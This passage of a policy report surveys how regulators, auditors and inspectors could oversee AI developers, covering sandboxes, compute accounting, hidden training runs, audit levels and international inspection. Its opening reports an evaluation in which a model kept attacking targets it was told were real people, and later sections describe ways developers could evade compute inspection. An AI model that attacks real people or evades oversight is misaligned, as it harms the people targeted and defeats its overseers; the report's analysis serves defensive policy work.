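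Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test, as Mythos 5 did during AISI's cyber evaluation. When AISI later told it repeatedly that its target was a real person, the model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. A more realistic-looking test would not necessarily have made this model more careful.

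The best evidence of how an AI system behaves outside a test is a record of what it does in real use. A sandbox can require this record, because the regulator and the developer can agree on logging before the trial begins. The record covers only situations that have already arisen, so it cannot show how the system would handle a new kind of emergency. It is also less useful if the checker cannot understand what the system was doing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

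### Counting computing power

Governments have treated the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough guide to how dangerous it might be. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Training at this scale takes thousands of chips, which inspectors can count.

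Suppose a run needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations, each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> a second, and the chips achieve 40% of that speed because they spend time waiting for data. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run needs

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{15}\times 0.4\times 86{,}400}\approx 2.9\ \text{million chip-days}$$

A data centre with 30,000 such chips would take about 96 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has can therefore work out the shortest time it would need to break a limit.

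The next step is compute accounting, in which the developer declares what its chips were doing and the inspector checks whether the unexplained time would be enough for a forbidden run. To rule out a hidden run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a site with 100,000 chips over 96 days, the inspector has to confirm what the chips were doing for about 70% of their total time. Over a full year, the share rises to about 92%, because the developer could spread the hidden run over more months.

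An inspector can test a developer's declaration about a training run by repeating part of the run. The developer saves copies of the model at regular points during training, and the inspector reruns randomly chosen stretches to see whether each leads from one copy to the next. If 10% of the stretches were false and every rerun of a false one exposed it, checking 30 would miss all the false ones about 4% of the time. Random sampling works better here than against an attacker using a chatbot, because the developer has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the inspector will pick. But it is still unclear whether a developer could construct false records that pass a partial rerun.

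### Six ways to check another state

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly from the RAND research institute, gives the fullest account of how rival states could do this. In its account, inspectors have to check both that AI chips are used as declared and within the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough for both checks.

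| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips keep protected records of what they run | A rival may not trust the manufacturer, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have inspected compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total chip use, and trusted computers rerun samples | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers |
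| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially and with some reward | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepted communications | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent. If they were fully independent and each missed a violation half the time, all six would miss it in only 1.6% of cases. But the three hardware layers are not ready, and the three that rely on people would all miss it in 12.5% of cases. Even that is optimistic, because one cause can defeat two layers. A government that frightens its engineers out of reporting a violation will probably frighten them in interviews too.

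States could start using the human layers with little preparation. Baker and colleagues think people will be able to circumvent the hardware layers until researchers solve a long list of problems and outsiders try hard to break the results. They also warn that verification could expose trade secrets or give too much power to whoever controls it, so they want to limit it to large-scale computing.

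Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more willing to use simple tools, and argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, chips that report their own location would need protection against tampering, but inspectors could visit a data centre now, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed.

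Inspectors could also limit what a site can be used for, without reading its code. Training across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions mostly requires sending text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group but only a slow connection to the outside. Such a group could serve customers efficiently but would be of little use in a large training run. Someone would still have to check that the site had not added a faster connection.

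Their argument is convincing for chips in known buildings, because nobody could remove 30,000 installed chips before inspectors arrived. It is less convincing for what those chips are computing. Inspectors can count machines by walking past them, but they need records, code or trusted equipment to check the computations. Scher and Thiergart accept that even their simple measures would require substantial political will, and for now American and Chinese inspectors in each other's data centres are a distant prospect.

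### How the count can fail

The most obvious way to evade inspection is to use chips the inspectors do not know about. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies can make advanced chips and a data centre might be well disguised. This works only if smuggling is rare and someone locates the existing chips.

A developer could also use fewer chips for longer. With 3,000 chips, the run in the example would take more than two and a half years, by which time the model might be out of date. Spreading the work across ten sites of 3,000 chips each would in theory cut that to 96 days. Slow connections between the sites make this inefficient today, but methods for distributed training are improving. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, which would make the regime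 more expensive and intrusive.

Better training methods could make the limit obsolete even if everyone obeys it. Suppose they halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability each year. After three years, a model that once needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need an eighth of that, and 30,000 chips could train it in 12 days. Regulators could lower the limit, but it would then cover more and more ordinary research.

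Developers also increasingly improve results by giving a finished model more computing power while it works. In AISI's cyber results, models with a computing budget 20 times as large completed tasks about seven times as long, without further training. A limit on training would not cover that extra computing power. It also would not affect someone who stole a finished model, because the thief would not have to train anything.

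### What a developer runs internally

Frontier companies use their strongest models internally before release, and sometimes never release them. Outsiders cannot query these models to find out what they are doing, and a short hidden job uses far fewer chips than training the model did. Even a complete record of large training runs would therefore leave most internal use unexplained.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance that an audit could provide. A level 1 audit takes a few weeks and relies heavily on the company's own statements. In a level 2 audit, auditors spend months gathering direct evidence, and can discover that a company ignores its own policies or publishes only its best test results. Neither kind of audit can detect an undisclosed training run or a secret copy of a model without safeguards.

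At level 3, several auditors examine the whole company continuously for years. With good compute accounting, they should find most major hidden training runs, though a sufficiently elaborate deception could still succeed. Level 4 is meant to detect even small hidden jobs, using tamper-resistant records, secure hardware and inspections at short notice. Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China might eventually need this level. In January 2026 they judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

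A level 1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A frontier developer could afford any of these, so access is a bigger obstacle than money. A sandbox agreement for one product gives the regulator no reason to look at the rest of the company, and an incident channel carries only what the company has already admitted to its government. A declaration that no other models exist would be as hard to check as the Soviet Union's declarations about its biological activities.

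Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. This gives the company an incentive to cooperate, but as with refused military inspections, a refusal is informative only if honest companies normally grant access. Frontier developers have plausible security reasons to refuse, so auditors would first need a secure way to inspect. Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying rewards to employees who reveal hidden computing. An engineer who has worked on an undeclared model can expose it without any new hardware, provided there is somewhere safe to report it and the recipients know enough to judge whether the report is true.

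## What a technical organisation needs in order to run them

An engineer who reports a hidden model needs to reach people who can judge whether the report is true, but few regulators employ enough people with that expertise. Testing institutes, standards bodies and auditors have them, but usually lack legal power over developers. Without it, they could run only the parts of a sandbox or inspection that don't require it.

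### What only a public authority can do

The Czech Standardization Agency is preparing its country's AI sandbox. In a 2026 questionnaire for AI developers and users, it distinguished a regulatory sandbox from a technical testbed and from legal advice (Dolejš, *Ovlivněte podobu regulatorního AI sandboxu v Česku*). In a regulatory sandbox, a company works with the competent authority on specific legal questions about its system and remains responsible for obeying the law. A technical testbed provides data, benchmarks and simulations for measuring accuracy, bias or security. Its results do not count as an interpretation of the law unless a competent regulator takes part. A legal adviser works only for the client and can represent it, while a regulator has to keep its official role.

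If a hiring tool rejects women more often than men, a testbed can measure the gap, and a lawyer can argue that it is lawful. Only the authority can promise not to fine the company for it, and a court might still disagree with the authority's reading of the law.

Buscemi and colleagues divide the work in much the same way. In their scheme, the authority carries out all six steps of checking a developer's internal controls, one of them jointly with the developer. Technical experts do, share or guide each of the six steps of hands-on testing, and the authority coordinates only one. The authority still reviews the testing plan beforehand, which matters because whoever chooses what to measure strongly influences the result.

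A body without legal power can run most of a sandbox, but it cannot exempt companies from rules. In October 2026 the Dubai Future Foundation opened an AI sandbox that offers companies technical and policy expertise. The relevant authorities must approve any exemption, according to WAM's *Dubai Future Foundation launches AI Sandbox* (2026).

### Nine conditions

A technical host needs a legal mandate that developers can rely on, and the Czech agency does not have one yet. Its director said earlier in 2026 that the sandbox would open in August, according to Lupa.cz's *V Česku bude možné už letos testovat umělou inteligenci bez hrozby pokut*. In November the government had only just approved the bill that provides for the sandbox, and parliament had yet to vote on it, according to Lupa.cz's *Česko má Radu pro umělou inteligenci, členy jsou Pěchouček nebo Rehák*. The bill makes the Czech Telecommunication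 Office the main supervisor of AI, so the agency would run a sandbox for rules that mostly other bodies enforce. The agency could start a pilot without the law, but participants would want the Telecommunication Office to confirm in writing that it will honour the advice they get.

The testing plan should guarantee access to models and records. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on developers' goodwill for access, and in autumn 2026 it had no access to one of Anthropic's new models. Buscemi and colleagues want a tamper-evident log of the data, code versions, settings and results of each test. Without one, a developer could run a test ten times and report only the best result.

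The organisation's funding should not depend on pleasing the companies it tests. The Czech industry ministry will pay for start-ups to use the country's sandbox free of charge. EU sandboxes may charge larger companies fees that only cover costs. These fees threaten independence less than an ordinary client's payment does, because an authority that makes no profit on them loses nothing by turning a developer away.

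Skilled staff are harder to find than computing power, at least for testing finished models. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve attacks on Britain's hardest simulated network cost about $2,000 in total, while the network took five months to build. The FCA hires expertise from Advai, a London company that is its technical partner for AI Live Testing, according to the FCA's announcement of the second cohort. Hiring a company is quick, but Advai also sells testing to organisations that use AI, so the FCA needs to know whether any participants are Advai's customers. Computing power matters more for checking training runs, because inspectors have to repeat part of the work on machines that both sides trust.

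The misconfigured tests of summer 2026 showed that a secure test environment needs to be checked by someone who did not build it. Buscemi and colleagues also want strict limits on what each person working in it can see and change.

Confidentiality is necessary, but it should not extend to serious dangers. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles security flaws in ordinary software, normally publishes a flaw 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not the software's maker has fixed it. A deadline would also suit AI testers, but if a model can help someone make a pathogen, the tester should report it to an authority rather than to the public.

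The host also needs freedom to publish, as Britain's medical regulator had with its AI Airlock. A host that lets the developer veto publication, as EU sandboxes do with exit reports, cannot warn other testers about a method that failed. A better agreement would let the developer remove trade secrets but not findings.

Liability cover has to include the host's mistakes as well as the developer's, because a host can also cause harm. In one case, 15 outside systems installed harmful software from a test that one of Anthropic's partners had set up. A university laboratory might not survive one large claim, so a government that asks it to run dangerous tests should insure it or cover its losses.

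Finally, somebody must be able to stop the trial. A host can switch off its own computers, but it cannot withdraw a product that a hospital is already using. An EU sandbox authority can suspend such a trial, so the host needs a named official there whom it can reach at night.

### The EU's testing facilities

The EU has built much of the equipment that technical hosts would need. Its four testing and experimentation facilities cover farming and food, healthcare, manufacturing, and cities. They take products that have worked in a laboratory and test them in real settings such as farms, factories and hospitals. Each facility has a budget of €40 million to €60 million, according to the European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities*. Half of the money comes from an EU programme and the rest from other sources, such as national governments and the facilities' own resources, and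 the facilities have sites in 16 member states, according to the Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs)*.

The healthcare facility, TEF-Health, is a network of 52 partners in nine countries, led by the Charité hospital in Berlin, and it publishes its prices. The French testing laboratory LNE charges €3,000 to €6,000 to check how well an AI system handles unusual inputs, and Lyon's public hospitals charge €22,000 to €44,000 for a full usability evaluation of a surgical device. Under the original plan, set out in TEF-Health's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, small firms would pay nothing and larger ones would pay the list price. Small firms now get discounts of up to €300,000 per company over three financial years.

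The facilities must be open to developers from all member states without discrimination, but places are limited. At TEF-Health, experts score each application out of 100, and the testers then choose whom to take. Up to 45 points depend on how well the applicant's needs match the services on offer and how far testing would advance the product. Another 15 depend on the applicant's budget and finances. No criterion covers how much harm the product could do. This is a sensible way to spend an innovation subsidy, but a regulator would also want to test dangerous products from companies with weak finances.

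A bad result has no automatic legal consequences. The facilities do not replace certification bodies, and the Commission expects them to support regulatory sandboxes only alongside national authorities. Some partners may also have a conflict of interest. LNE, for example, advertises that its services prepare companies for the AI Act and can lead to the CE mark, the label a product needs for sale in the EU. The Commission's recitals, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), allow notified bodies to take part in sandboxes if this does not compromise their duties. The safest rule would bar organisations from assessing products they have helped to prepare.

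The AI Act also provides for laboratories that work for the authorities. Its *Article 84* requires the European Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure". Such a laboratory would suit a sandbox better than one that has to attract developers.

TEF-Health's discounts end by 31 December 2027, and national sandboxes have until August 2027 to open, so the two might overlap for only five months. The discounts will also have ended before August 2028, when the AI Act's duties start for high-risk systems in products such as medical devices. Applicants for the EU funding had to present a business plan for operating without it. Unless governments replace that funding once it ends, the facilities will depend more on the developers whose products they test.

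### Singapore's outside testers

In February 2025 Singapore began matching companies that use generative AI with specialist testing firms. The organisers were the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a regulator, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. The pilot matched 17 companies with 16 testers, from Singapore and eight other places, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*.

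The testers examined finished applications instead of the models inside them. A good score for the underlying model would not be enough, because an application connects the model to a company's own data and systems, which adds ways to fail. The acceptable error rate also depends on the use, since a mistake in a clinic matters more than one in a customer-service chatbot.

The pilot led to the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). IMDA's starter kit for testing language models serves as its baseline guidance. The Edge Singapore reported in 2026 that the two programmes had together tested 30 applications in 14 sectors. Some were AI agents, and some were exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads. Under the Czech definitions, the programme is closer to a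 technical testbed than to a regulatory sandbox, because its main service is testing by private firms rather than a ruling on the law.

Companies join voluntarily, so a company with something to hide can decline to take part. The findings inform testing standards and the company's own decisions, but they do not determine whether a product may stay on the market.

Singapore's next step is to accredit the firms that companies hire to attack their AI products before release. Its digital minister announced the programme in May 2026, and it is due to start by the third quarter, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). Testers must show technical competence, operational readiness and sound finances, and prove that they can do what they advertise. Advai and the accounting firms EY and PwC were among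 those that expressed early interest.

The requirement for sound finances may help more than it seems to, because a tester with many clients can afford to lose one over an unfavourable report. But the criteria that The Edge Singapore lists do not include independence from clients. The government launched the pilot partly to grow the market for outside testing, according to MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*. The AI Verify Foundation therefore promotes the testing industry and decides which firms in it deserve trust, and these two jobs will conflict if it has to reject a large tester.

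### Auditors and private verifiers

Most AI developers can still refuse an outside audit. But in July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first such state law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Even when audits are compulsory, an auditor has a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays it, as companies do in finance. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year. Congress then created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. AI auditors may need such rules even more, because at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, one frontier developer could provide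 a large share of a small auditor's income.

In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed going further and licensing private regulators for AI. The government would set the goals, and every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator to write and enforce the detailed rules. Regulators that failed to meet the goals would lose their licences. Competition might produce better methods of oversight, but it might also draw developers to the most lenient regulator. If the goal is to prevent a rare disaster, the government might not find out which regulator was too lenient until a disaster had happened.

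An authority could remove much of this pressure by assigning auditors. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists tested the idea on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid had often reported illegal pollution as just within the limit. In the experiment, the organisers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less.

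An AI audit is harder to recheck than a chimney reading, so the effect might be smaller. There are also few qualified AI auditors. But a levy on all frontier developers could pay for the same arrangement, which would require no new technology.

An audit also needs consequences. A financial auditor who refuses to approve a company's accounts can damage its share price and access to credit. An AI auditor should at least have to report a serious failure to the regulator, even if the developer objects.

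### International inspectorates

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for inspections between rival states. Its inspectors compare a country's records of nuclear material with what they count, weigh and sample on site. Member states pay for most of this through compulsory contributions, so the agency does not depend on fees from the plants it inspects. A state can reject individual inspectors, but if it blocks inspections altogether, the agency's 35-country board can report it to the UN Security Council.

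North Korea tested every part of this system in the early 1990s. Samples from its nuclear site suggested that it had separated plutonium, a bomb material, more often than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two more locations, and North Korea refused. The agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council that April. The Council called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty, and in 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear bomb. The inspectors had found the discrepancy, but the governments that received their findings could not agree on an effective response.

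Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear inspections, others can presume that a state which refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation. They add that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation. That rule would be stronger, because other states would not have to prove what the refusing state was hiding. It would also make refusals more informative, since honest states would have less reason to refuse.

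An AI inspectorate would need its own safeguards. Nuclear inspectors can measure material without learning how to build a better bomb, but someone who copied a frontier model would have the whole product. Baker and colleagues would limit inspections to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Some monitoring devices could also shut chips down, so several parties would have to approve any shutdown to prevent whoever controlled the inspectorate from disabling a rival's industry.

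### Should technical bodies do more?

A laboratory can write a new test without waiting for a legislature, and supporters of technical bodies cite this speed as their first advantage. The administration around a test can still be slow. TEF-Health expects to take 45 working days just to evaluate an application. A host for frontier models would need standing agreements with developers so that testing could start within days.

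Expertise is a better argument, though it has limits. Buscemi and colleagues warn that good testing software cannot determine which questions to ask or how much weight to give the answers.

Technical bodies may also be more acceptable to rivals, since engineers can exchange warnings about a software flaw even when their governments barely speak. But FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Governments that want an incident channel to keep working during a crisis should exempt safety messages from sanctions beforehand.

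The main objection is that developers may capture the organisations that test them. Developers and testers often recruit from the same small group of specialists, and a tester without legal powers depends on developers for access. Regulators face similar pressure, as the FCA did when it counted its sandbox participants' fundraising as a success. Giving the testing to a public authority would therefore not solve the problem by itself, but public funding and limits on staff moving straight from a tester to a developer would help.

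Critics also worry about accountability. If an EU authority rejects a sandbox applicant, the applicant can appeal, see its file and demand reasons. A company that fails a private laboratory's test may not have these rights, and a member of the public who thinks the test was too easy may not either. Leaving the final decision to a public authority answers most of this objection, if the authority understands the test results well enough to disagree with them.

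Competition for clients is easier to control. ÚNMZ, the Czech office that will oversee the country's AI certifiers, has said that it will not certify systems or sell advice in competition with them. The same office is the founder of the sandbox but leaves the running of it to the standardization agency. Larger countries could separate the roles further, with the work divided roughly as follows:

| Task | Who would run it | Conditions |
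|---|---|---|
| Suspending a rule, promising not to fine, interpreting the law | Public authority | A clear mandate, published criteria and a right of appeal |
| Writing the testing plan | Authority and developer, with technical advice | Access, records and stopping rules settled in advance |
| Hosting and running tests | Public testing institute or facility | Public money or fees at cost, independently checked isolation, liability cover |
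| Stopping a trial | The host for its own computers, the authority for products in use | A contact who can act at any hour |
| Writing the exit report | Authority, using the host's results | The developer may remove trade secrets but not findings |
| Auditing a frontier developer | Licensed private auditor | An authority assigns the auditor, pays from a levy and rechecks some results |
| Accrediting testers and auditors | Public body that does not sell or promote testing | Regular checks of competence and independence |
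| Passing on incident warnings | Incident-response team, alongside a government contact | A duty to report danger and an exemption from sanctions |
| Inspecting data centres in rival states | International inspectorate | A treaty, compulsory contributions, and refusal counted as a breach |
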